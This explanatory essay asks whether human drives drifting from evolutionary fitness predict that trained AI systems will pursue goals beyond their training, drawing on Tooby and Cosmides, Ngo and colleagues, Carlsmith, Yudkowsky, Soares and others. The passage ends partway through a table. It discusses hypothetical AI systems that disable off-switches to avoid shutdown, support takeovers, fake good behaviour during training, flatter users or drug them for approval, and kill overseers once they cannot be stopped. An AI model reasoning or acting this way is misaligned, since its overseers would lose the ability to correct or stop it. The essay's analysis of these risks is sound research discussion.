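# Human drives outside their ancestral environment, and what they show about the goals of trained AI systems

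## Drives, fitness and the scope of a goal

Humans have drives such as hunger, sexual desire and the wish for respect because these drives helped their ancestors leave surviving descendants. People now live among artificial sweeteners, contraceptives and audiences of millions, where the same drives often no longer have that effect. Writers on AI safety treat this history as evidence about AI systems, which are also trained under one set of conditions and then used under others. Some infer from the human case that a goal learned in a narrow setting will come to extend far beyond it. Judging that inference requires some terms from evolutionary biology and machine learning.

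### Selection, fitness and proxy drives

Organisms pass most of their traits to their offspring. Individuals differ in those traits, and some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Traits that raise the rate of reproduction therefore become more common over the generations, a process called natural selection. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), an early statement of evolutionary psychology, reserves the word "adaptation" for a trait that spread because it dealt with a recurring problem better than the alternatives in the population did.

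Biologists measure success in natural selection as fitness. Because relatives share many of the same genes, the full measure, inclusive genetic fitness, counts both an organism's own offspring and its effect on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a sibling's child carries on average a quarter, so helping a sister raise two extra children spreads one's genes as much as raising one extra child of one's own. Strictly, fitness describes how well a design can be expected to do, so a man killed by lightning before he has children may still have had excellent adaptations.

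The ancestral environment of a trait is the range of conditions in which selection favoured it. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical summary of the conditions that were relevant to the trait while selection was shaping it. Conditions count for more if they were frequent or had large effects on reproduction. They write that the ancestral environment "is not a place or a habitat, or even a time period", though the phrase often brings to mind a Stone Age savannah. Each adaptation has its own, so the ancestral environment of the eye differs from that of the language faculty. The summary can also include variation, since a trait may reflect both the average temperature and the usual swings around it.

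None of this gives an organism the aim of spreading its genes. Tooby and Cosmides call it a "seductive error" to treat what the evolutionary process tends to produce as something that organisms strive for. Organisms have mechanisms that respond to cues. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of avoiding inbreeding, which raises the risk of inherited disease. For most of human history, the children one grew up with were usually relatives, and people appear to have a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens sexual interest later. Some Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. These children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable partners, because the mechanism still responded to early contact when it no longer indicated kinship.

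A proxy drive is a motivation that selection favoured because acting on it usually raised fitness, although fitness is not its goal. Divergence occurs when a drive stops producing the effect for which selection favoured it, as in the kibbutzim.

### Models, rewards and sandboxes

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers usually set these parameters by gradient descent rather than writing the model's behaviour by hand. They score what the model does, calculate which small change to each parameter would improve the score, make all the changes together, and repeat this many times.

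*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a common two-stage training method. The model first learns to predict large amounts of data, such as text, and then practises tasks for which it receives a reward, a number that records how well it did. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, applies "reward" more loosely to any feedback signal that training turns into changes to the model. This section uses the looser sense. In either sense, reward plays roughly the same role for a model as fitness does for an organism. It determines which changes persist, but nothing guarantees that the model will aim at it.

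Training is usually divided into episodes, which in everyday usage are natural units such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which the developers give a reward. Carlsmith distinguishes these from the incentivized episode, the period over which training pressures a model to care about results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can have penalised the model for neglecting results that come more than six months after it acts, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most. It may be far shorter, and it need not match what developers call an episode.

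A sandbox is a closed training environment whose rewards depend only on what happens inside it. An example is an isolated computer on which a model writes a program and automatic tests grade it. The sandbox limits training in space, as the episode limits it in time.

### Three axes of scope

Ngo and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Tooby and Cosmides mean something similar when they say that some psychological mechanisms seek goals. These mechanisms regulate behaviour until the world matches a state that the organism represents internally. On both accounts a goal has content, and the goal's scope is how much of the world that content covers.

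Ngo and colleagues call goals "broadly-scoped" when they apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". This definition gives scope three axes: space, time and the range of situations in which the goal still guides behaviour. A wish for the respect of one's village is narrower in space than a wish for the respect of people on every continent. Carlsmith illustrates scope in time by contrasting a model that seeks as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes with one that seeks gold coins over all time. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues list several kinds of unfamiliar situation: the goal could be achieved to an extreme extent, it conflicts sharply with another goal, the case is an untypical example of the goal, or the agent can affect the outcome only with low probability. For a liking of sweet food, these would be an unlimited supply of cake,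 a choice between cake and health, a sweetener with no sugar in it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cake.

A goal's scope in space and time is how far away the things it concerns are, while its scope across situations is the range of circumstances in which the system still pursues it. A goal can therefore apply in many new situations and still concern only things close at hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned some general representation of obedience, and they suggest that advanced systems might similarly carry a goal over to longer time horizons and more ambitious behaviour. But an instruction in French concerns nothing more distant than the same instruction in English, so a reader can accept the result and still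 doubt that a model trained on ten-minute tasks will come to pursue goals that extend into next year.

Let *h* be a complete history of the world, let *U*(*h*) be the value that a goal assigns to it, and let *S* be a setting, such as everything that happens in one sandbox during one episode. The goal is local to *S* if *U*(*h*) = *U*(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ agree on everything inside *S*, even if they differ elsewhere. Otherwise it is nonlocal, meaning that a difference outside *S* alone can change the value. Scope extension in space or time means that *U* has come to depend on facts outside the setting that shaped the goal.

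The edge of *S* is fairly sharp for a sandbox, but a human ancestral environment is a statistical summary with no definite boundary. Whether a human drive has extended its scope is therefore often a matter of degree, and depends on how far its present objects are from the usual ancestral case.

### Divergence, scope extension and reach of means

Divergence and scope extension are separate changes, and either can happen without the other.

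| | The drive concerns about as much of the world as before | The drive concerns more of the world than before |
|---|---|---|
| **It still serves fitness** | Thirst that leads a person to drink clean water | Saving for great-grandchildren not yet born, where the money helps them to raise families |
| **It no longer serves fitness** | Liking sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy | Wanting fame among strangers not yet born |

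A taste for sweetness was useful because sweet food was rich in energy, a connection that sucralose breaks. The scope of the goal has hardly changed, though. A person who enjoys sucralose is still enjoying a present sensation in their own mouth, and the goal has extended only to a new situation, in which the sweet thing is untypical. The desire for posthumous fame has grown in scope as well as losing its benefit. The respect of neighbours could bring an ancestor allies, protection and mates, but admirers born three centuries from now can do nothing for the person they admire. Someone who wants their admiration has a goal about people outside any group in which the drive could have improved fitness. In the case of concern for great-grandchildren, the scope grows but the benefit to fitness remains.

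An argument that AI goals will spread beyond their training settings needs human cases from the right-hand column of the table. Cases like sucralose support only the weaker conclusion that a drive can persist after its original benefit has gone. Ngo and colleagues offer a case of the required kind, the wish for approval. They think people once wanted it from local peers and now want it from the whole world and later generations too.

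An agent's behaviour can also come to affect more of the world while its goal stays the same. When a man in Norway orders sugar from Brazil, his order involves a ship, two ports and several banks, but he still wants only a taste in his own mouth. If he learned that his parcel had arrived and the rest of the cargo had sunk, his sweet tooth would give him no reason to mind. In the notation above, *U* depends only on what he tastes, although the causes of what he tastes extend across an ocean. Technology and skill can extend the effects of an agent's behaviour without changing what it wants, so an observer who sees only the behaviour can easily mistake far-reaching effects for a far-reaching goal.

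Local goals can still be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that, under intense enough optimization, a modest goal such as solving one math problem correctly could lead a system to take over large amounts of computing power to check its answer again and again. But he distinguishes a system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips across all time and space from one whose goal is to make three to five paperclips before five o'clock today. The second system has little to gain from drastic measures, since it can get almost all of the available value by ordinary means.

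### Why scope bears on resistance to correction

The scope of a system's goal matters for safety largely because it affects whether the system has any reason to resist being switched off or corrected. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, illustrates the incentive with a small game. A system receives a payoff of *U*\* if it completes its task and 0 if someone stops it first. It can disable its off-switch, but doing so lowers its payoff by *c*, which is less than *U*\*. If it expects a stop order that it cannot ignore, disabling the switch is better, because *U*\* − *c* is more than 0. Now suppose that the goal concerns only what happens in a sandbox during one episode, and that the episode is over. The system has its *U*\* whether or not anyone switches it off, so disabling the switch would only lower its payoff to *U*\* − *c*. A change of goal works like a shutdown here, since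 a system with a new goal no longer pursues the old one. The same reasoning applies to takeover by AI systems. Carlsmith argues that if no takeover could succeed for at least six months, a system that cares only about reward within a shorter episode has no incentive to support one, and might gain by reporting the plans of others. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* notes that such a system also loses nothing if its developers withdraw it from use.

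A system with a local goal still has a reason to avoid shutdown while its task is unfinished. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a machine that fetches coffee, for which survival is useful only until the errand is done. The longer the episode, the longer that reason lasts, and Carlsmith expects developers to want systems that can handle long tasks. He also warns that a goal may look confined to an episode when it isn't. For example, a system that cares whether anyone ever edits the recorded reward for today's work has a goal that extends indefinitely into the future. Hudson observes that goals that concern at most the next step often do leave a system open to correction, but they reduce its performance.

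A system whose goal has broad scope will not necessarily resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the usual argument that most agents will avoid shutdown because survival helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several final goals, and one of them could be respect for human preferences, which could outweigh whatever survival would add to the rest. He also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which makes six assumptions about how an agent chooses, including that its preferences are consistent and that it does not mind manipulating the shutdown button in itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The theorem takes the preference as given. A goal whose scope ends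 with the episode may leave an agent with no preference between running on and stopping once the episode is over. A goal that extends further can supply one, though the agent's other goals may still lead it to accept shutdown.

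## What the argument from evolution claims

The argument from evolution treats natural selection as a training process and human beings, with their proxy drives, as its product. Proponents expect AI systems to depart from their training much as humans have departed from fitness. They seldom list every step, but assembled from their writings the argument runs like this:

1. Over many generations, natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
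2. Humans did not acquire fitness as a goal. They acquired proxy drives.
3. Once humans had the intelligence and technology to change their surroundings, they kept following those drives in ways that no longer served fitness.
4. Training an AI system by gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respects made premises 2 and 3 true.
5. Advanced AI systems will act in conditions very unlike those of their training, with many more options than they had there.

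The argument's conclusion is that an advanced AI system will probably not have the target of its training as its goal, and that outside training it will pursue something else.

Critics dispute different steps. Quintin Pope, for example, mostly criticizes premise 4, that the two processes are alike. The conclusion does not specify what the "something else" will be. Some proponents add that nobody can predict it, and others that it will cover more of the world than the training did. Each of these additions needs a further premise about humans.

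### Trained minds do not adopt the target

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the earliest of the main texts and discusses only humans. It asks why human brains contain so many motives but no desire for fitness. Yudkowsky describes the creature one might have expected instead, which would have sex only to reproduce and give up sweets once they harmed its reproductive prospects. It would not need hunger to make it eat, as long as it knew that starving creatures leave no young. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle, but that it didn't evolve because earlier animals already had rewards for particular events, and brains that could plan then planned how to get those rewards. Selection for fitness alone had therefore produced many separate motives, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

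Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like those of humans, will kill everyone. In point 16, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function (the measure of error that gradient descent reduces) does not put a copy of that function inside the system for it to keep pursuing when its surroundings change. He cites humans as evidence and adds that there seem to be deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again.

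In point 15, Yudkowsky puts the start of farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and he holds that even farming did not immediately break the link between people's behaviour and fitness. The link broke later, during a burst of new technology that included contraception, when many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. A system could therefore stay close to its target through many gains in ability and then depart from it in several ways at once.

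This conclusion is compatible with a good outcome. Yudkowsky is glad that humans do not care only about fitness. If a model trained to earn high ratings came to care about its users' welfare instead, it would have failed to adopt its target, but its developers would be pleased.

### What they want instead is hard to predict

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a bolder claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the fourth chapter, they argue that developers do not get what they train for. They call the link between an AI's training and its eventual wants "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's thesis but consider the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

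Proponents of the argument point to traits that would have surprised anyone who knew only that selection favours reproduction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) mentions the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, and the human invention of sucralose. Such outcomes are hard to predict partly because a trait can spread by chance, when its bearers happen to do well, and partly because selection shapes behaviour indirectly. For example, it favoured a taste for sugar rather than a wish for energy. A parallel case in AI would be a system that learned in training to make people express approval and, once it has more power, finds that drugging them works best.

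*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, applies the same reasoning to present-day chatbots. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts, perhaps with no idea that this will provide food later. Natural selection could produce that impulse far more easily than it could produce a squirrel that plans for its descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares think that chatbots which flatter their users have picked up a comparable impulse. The goal of being helpful and the goal of getting people to say they were helped fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one a model learns.

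Their conclusion about unpredictability needs this premise:

6. Nobody who knew only the selection pressures on human ancestors could have predicted what humans would come to want.

Falk Lieder rejects it in a comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a critical review of the book. Lieder argues that any agent with limited resources will have detectors that register when it has reached a useful subgoal, such as finding food. These detectors will check only a few features and will be precise only about distinctions that mattered in the past, so a new object that shares those features will set them off. Ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception all fit this pattern, so Lieder thinks developers should be able to predict similar failures in AI systems and prevent or contain them. Erich Grunewald replies that this method of prediction works for sucralose but not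 for poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism, which are further removed from any such detector.

Lieder and Grunewald both have a point. Lieder's reasoning would help a developer look for inputs that fool a model in the way sucralose fools the tongue, but it would not have led anyone to expect monasteries. Grunewald accepts that the reasoning may still show that failures of this kind are very likely, even where it doesn't let us predict which ones will occur.

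### Their goals widen

Neither of these conclusions concerns scope. A mind can lack its training target, and can want something nobody foresaw, while caring only about the next ten minutes. The claim that goals will come to cover more of the world needs its own premise:

7. Human drives have come to concern more of the world than the conditions that shaped them.

Ngo and colleagues are unusual in arguing that goals can become wider in scope. They support this with a brief human example, that people now seek approval worldwide and across generations. Elsewhere in the paper, they use social approval as an example of a goal that humans evolved because it correlated with fitness. That use bears only on whether minds adopt the goals they are selected or trained for.

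The approval example does not establish that people's goals have grown in scope. Someone with a million followers can reach more people than a villager could, but may want only what the villager wanted, the pleasant sense of being liked. In that case, the person's reach has grown but the goal is still local. Ngo and colleagues also say that people both evolved to seek the approval of those around them and grow up seeking it, so upbringing may account for part of any growth in the goal's scope.

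Most of their case for broad goals does not depend on evolution. Besides the example of the model that learned to obey in English and then also obeyed in French, they suggest that an unrestricted goal, such as following instructions, may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with a time limit, and that training may favour simple solutions. Language models and similar networks often succeed at longer versions of a task than those they were trained on. Finally, developers may train models directly on long projects, such as scientific research. Goals learned that way could be broad, but no broader than the training, so they would not be cases of scope extension.

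Yudkowsky's argument needs goals to be broad, but he says less about why they would be. Point 19 of *AGI Ruin* holds that current methods can at best direct a system towards its own inputs and rewards, not towards particular things in the outside world, and that humans came to care about outside things only partly, and by accident. He thinks that a goal about reward would be lethal anyway, because a powerful system would kill everyone to control its reward forever. This scenario assumes a goal that extends far beyond the present episode, which the examples of food and sex give no reason to expect.

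### Capabilities and the sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. As a system moves beyond the conditions of its training, he expects its skills to carry over better than its good behaviour. He calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn". He again uses humans as his example. People landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But when they became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

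Soares explains the asymmetry with the image of an attractor well, a basin into which things slide from many starting points. Different kinds of training teach much the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. *AGI Ruin* adds that a false belief leads to a failed prediction, and training then changes whatever produced the error. Training does not correct a goal in this way if the goal leads to perfect scores in training but would do harm elsewhere. Soares calls what the system aims at a "free parameter".

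Soares also thinks that greater ability will undo earlier safety training. He imagines a company that trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes much more capable and starts to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with whatever it is pursuing. Soares compares the earlier successes to chimpanzees learning from human cues more easily than squirrels do, which would not make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to remove its own hunger drive.

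Soares's claim makes premise 5, about new conditions, much stronger. On his account, a system will still be good at what it does when it fails in the new conditions, and its good behaviour beforehand will have been weak evidence of how it would behave there. The claim is hard to test in time, and Soares admits that people who doubt it now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a left turn.

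One commenter on his post questions whether ability and the single-minded pursuit of goals must arrive together. The commenter notes that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy did not teach people to make large objects out of it. Reasoning well about science and pursuing goals coherently might likewise share a structure but appear at very different levels of ability. Some writers argue, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and is mostly pessimistic.

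The sharp left turn does not support premise 7, that drives widen. Soares measures the human leap by airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, which are measures of what humans can do.

### Weak and strong versions

The argument from evolution has a weak and a strong version, which differ in how far the human case supports a forecast of disaster. Kaj Sotala distinguished them in the comments on his post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). In the weak version, the purpose for which a process created a behaviour has no further influence once the behaviour exists. There is then no particular reason to expect an AI that pursues a goal in one context to pursue it in a sufficiently different one, and its behaviour may drift by an unknown amount. In the strong version, the human record gives good reason to expect a drift that makes the original goal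 unrecognisable and is catastrophic by default.

Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. In his post, he challenges premise 1, that selection shaped humans for fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, such as caring about one's children, and that fitness measures only how strongly selection favours them. Humans still have most of those traits, so he sees some reason to hope that AI systems will keep the traits they were trained to have.

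The commenter who drew this distinction thinks the weak version is dangerous enough. Suppose an AI wants to make tiny metal squiggles, and people will switch it off unless it keeps them happy. It will keep them happy until they can no longer switch it off, and then the same drive will lead it to kill them and make squiggles. Human drives such as curiosity and fear of death specify very little about what to do, so they can produce entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. Old drives led people to eradicate smallpox, though it might look like the work of a new one.

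Sotala answers that people from the distant past who learned that smallpox had been eradicated would understand the motive and might well cheer. If AI systems extended their drives in this way, humans would generally be content. This reply doesn't apply to the squiggle example, but only because the AI in that example wanted something alien from the start. The human case cannot show how often training produces wants like that.

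The strong version therefore needs support beyond the weak one, because having no reason to expect that a goal will carry over is different from having a reason to expect that it will not. Yudkowsky and Soares supply that support by arguing that very few possible goals would lead to a good future for humans, and that an unpredictable goal will therefore almost certainly be a bad one. A critic could reject this claim without disputing anything about evolution.

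### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson objects that the argument is not specific to AI and would apply equally to humanity's own descendants. In his paraphrase, the book argues that knowing how selection or training formed a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions, that later AI systems will be powerful enough to kill us, and that most of the things they could want would lead them to do so. Hanson then divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a large "them", where "they" have changed through selection or training. Nobody can predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than we are. By the same reasoning, they will kill us, so we ought to prevent any large group of changed descendants from ever existing. Hanson thinks an argument with this consequence proves too much.

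He considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is that AI may change faster than people do, but he notes that human culture also changes quickly, and he doubts that clock time matters apart from how much the creatures experience in it. The second is that AI systems may be easier to mould, but he thinks culture makes humans highly mouldable too. He also doubts that we can predict nothing from a mind's training, and that people will lose all influence after an early stage.

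One reply under his essay compares minds to engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a working engine, but that does not mean every change to an engine's design will break it. Careful changes by people who understand engines may be fine, while random changes will eventually ruin it. This answers the charge that the argument condemns every change. The reply also concedes a good deal to Hanson, since much cultural change is not carefully designed either, and it does not settle how closely the training of AI systems resembles careful design.

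A better reply came up in his earlier debates, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that human values have a stable core because people are a particular kind of biological creature. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that an ancient Greek or Egyptian would, after the first shock, see much to like in the modern world, and he credited this to features of biological humans. The reply depends on the difference between making a mind and changing its circumstances. Human descendants will, at least for a long while, inherit roughly our brains and drives, and culture will work on those, whereas gradient descent begins with a network that has no drives.

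Hanson also answers this objection. He says people make AI systems in their own image and train them, under social and commercial pressure, to act as if they shared human values, which is roughly how people bring up children. The objection depends largely on how much human motivation AI systems actually acquire this way, which is a factual question. It also still applies to descendants so remote or so altered that they no longer share our biology.

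### One species, observed by its own members

Soares calls humans "the one real example" of the development of intelligence, and Yudkowsky calls them "our one data point". Yudkowsky warns against people who set this case aside for examples where no outer process, such as selection, produced a general intelligence.

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that training a mind hard enough on a simple criterion always gives it that criterion as a goal. But a single case is only weak evidence of how often such processes fail. Let *p* be the fraction of these processes that produce minds which depart from their targets, and suppose an observer initially regards every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one departure, the observer's average estimate of *p* rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but there is still a 1 in 4 chance that *p* is below 1/2. The calculation also assumes premise 4,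 that the human case is a fair sample of the relevant kind, which critics dispute.

Whether humans are the only case depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, points out that selection also made bacteria and trees. Every species is relevant to the claim that selection does not install fitness as a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use squirrels as an example, along with beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water and ignore leaks that they can see but not hear. But humans are the only example of what a mind does once it can adopt the criterion that shaped it, because the other species could not have understood fitness.

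Other comparisons add examples of a different kind. The commenter who raised matter and energy also asked Soares whether bringing up a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence. There are billions of such examples, but each child starts with a brain that selection has already equipped with drives. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom another commenter quotes under Hanson's essay, points to dogs. Breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression, and most dogs are friendly. Much like AI developers, the breeders knew what they wanted, but no dog has become more capable than its breeders. The commenter on Soares's post adds that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI training, so citing humans without examining the differences cannot show which proposals will fail.

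The human case is weak evidence of how readily processes like natural selection produce general intelligence. Only a species with general intelligence can ask the question, so any species that asks will find that selection has produced it at least once. This bias does not affect the evidence that humans departed from selection's target, since a species that cared only about fitness could presumably have asked the question too.

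The other distortion comes from measuring change by human values, which are themselves the product whose drift is in question. Sotala does this when he finds ancient motives easy to understand, as does Mowshowitz when he thinks an Egyptian would come to like modern life. Yudkowsky notices the problem when he approves of human desires and adds that he is a human who says so. The same history might look like a much larger departure if measured by numbers of descendants. The developers of an AI system, like natural selection, are the source of the target, so they would not be reassured by a system that was content with its own goals.

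Humans provide more than one observation of how goals widen, because each human drive had its own ancestral conditions and its own objects. Some drives may have come to concern distant people and future centuries, while others are still directed at a taste or a touch. These drives are not independent cases, since they share a brain and a history, but comparing them can show which kinds of drive widen, which a single judgment about humanity as a whole cannot.

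## Why selection built drives for cues instead of a drive for fitness

An animal choosing what to eat cannot observe how the meal will affect its number of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides point out that fitness is a long-term consequence of present acts, so a goal has to refer to something the organism can detect when it acts. They call these signs cues. A cue is useful if it accompanied higher fitness often enough among the organism's ancestors, as sweetness accompanied energy. Proxy drives are drives for cues, or for states that organisms recognise by cues.

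### Eating before understanding

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how squirrels could have come to hoard nuts. Food was scarce in winter, and many ancestral squirrels died before mating in spring. Mutation produced squirrels with different preferences, including a slight urge to hide nuts. Squirrels with this urge survived a little more often, so the urge spread and became a compulsion.

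A few studies have found that squirrels fail to recover 70 per cent or more of their nuts, mostly, it seems, because they forget where they put them. A squirrel that wanted to pass on its genes might hoard better, because it could plan to hide its nuts in places that were safer and easier to remember. But such planning needs a brain that has concepts of winter, food and mating and understands how they are linked, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter before any such brain existed.

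Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, considers the same problem by imagining evolution as a designer. The designer could give an agent a list of responses to every situation, but a rich environment contains far too many situations. The agent would get stuck when something unexpected happened, like a character in an old video game. The designer could instead give the agent the ultimate goal and have it calculate how every possible action would affect its fitness, but Page thinks this would be far too demanding for any nervous system.

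Rewarding a cue avoids both difficulties. The animal doesn't need a list, because it can learn for itself which actions bring the cue, and it doesn't need to calculate anything about its descendants. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter on it, mates in spring, and has young in summer. If the only reward came with the young, the animal would struggle to work out which of its many acts had earned it, but a pleasant taste arrives within seconds. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes such reward signals as correlating with reproduction at long distance and with behaviour at short distance.

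Yudkowsky and Soares use taste to show why selection favoured drives for cues, which were simpler to build. For our ancestors to want nutrition itself, they would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's healthiness relates to its taste and smell, and for connecting this knowledge to preferences about eating. The genome had limited room, and connecting the taste of sugar to pleasure, which already motivated animals, took up far less of it. The resulting drive was a proxy for a proxy, since flavour indicated nutrition and nutrition raised fitness.

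Selection didn't replace these drives with a drive for fitness even once people could reason about distant consequences. The existing rewards had evolved first, and Yudkowsky adds that selection cannot redesign a whole brain at once. A drive for fitness would also have been of little use, because ancestors who set out to maximize fitness would probably have known too little to do it well. Nobody had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists worked out much of what affects reproductive success only in recent decades. Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce ones that pursue fitness.

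### Organisms as executors of adaptations

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) stated the same idea earlier, describing organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Past selection built mechanisms that cause behaviour by responding to present circumstances. Selection cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who regards people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms, if any, make people like salt, and how these matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They think any goals such mechanisms have are probably ones like staying warm or protecting one's infant.

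Cues can be more complex than a taste. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) mention that a rat will eat an unfamiliar food if it has smelled that food on another rat's mouth, but not if it has smelled it elsewhere on the other rat's body. A greylag gosling learns to treat the first large moving thing that stays near it after hatching as its parent. Rules like these let animals cope with foods and parents that differ from one generation to the next, but they still depend on regularities, such as the first large creature near a gosling normally being a goose.

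A mechanism can stop doing its job while people keep reproducing successfully. Tooby and Cosmides note that the human population grew from about five million to five billion over ten thousand years. They attribute most or all of this growth to better food production, medicine and public health, whose effects could hide failures in many other mechanisms. To tell whether a drive still works as it did, we have to examine the particular job selection favoured it for, because the total number of children combines the effects of all the drives.

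Tooby and Cosmides also claim that no mechanism could maximize fitness in every environment. A rule that worked everywhere could not rely on any cue, because the same cue can indicate different things in different environments, as early contact did in the kibbutzim. Without cues, a rule could only choose at random.

The argument by Tooby and Cosmides does not rule out Yudkowsky's view that a creature could in principle want only fitness. It shows that a mind must begin with some assumptions about its surroundings, but such a mind could still aim at descendants and revise its assumptions as it learned more. By contrast, a woman raised on a kibbutz knows that the boys from her nursery are not her brothers, yet this knowledge does not change whom she finds attractive. The main obstacles to a drive for fitness therefore seem to be the order in which abilities evolved and the resources needed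 to build one.

### Exaggerated cues

Selection can adjust an animal's response only to the cues its ancestors met, so an object outside that range may produce a stronger response than the real thing. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied such responses with models. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described how the oystercatcher, a shore bird, will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

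Similar mistakes occur outside experiments. In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The glass was brown and shiny with small bumps near the base, like a female's wing cases. When the biologists placed bottles on open ground, males mounted those too. Ancestral males that approached anything large, brown and shiny usually found a female, so selection did not make them more discriminating.

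People deliberately make things like the bottles that the beetles came across by accident. Tooby and Cosmides list saccharine, erotic magazines, narcotics, and the characters in films and novels, whom the mind treats as part of its social world. Each provides a cue without the benefit that used to accompany it. They add that human planning also gets its goals from ancestral cues. Intelligence therefore doesn't automatically correct the mistake, and can make it worse by helping people produce stronger cues more easily.

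### Searching for the best inner reward

These accounts explain why selection might have favored drives for cues, but they leave open whether an animal with a direct drive for fitness would have done better. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a simple version of this question on a computer. Their agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to prefer those that led to more reward. Each agent had a fitness score, which measured how well its life had gone, and a separate reward function, which generated the signals it learned from. The researchers tried thousands of reward functions and compared the average fitness each produced.

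In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added a point of fitness and water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values to the combinations of hunger and thirst. Many produced more fitness than the best function based on eating alone, and all of these penalized thirst itself. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. Too large a penalty for thirst lowered fitness, however, because the agents then drank when they should have been eating.

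In another experiment, food was kept in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a life of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not gain any fitness during that period. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant just after the agent opened a box. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food arrived, they already knew where the boxes were and how to use them, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn this.

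A 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a learner with a more serious limitation. The learner, a bird, had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It couldn't see the worm from a distance, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird's model of the world did not include where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

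| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
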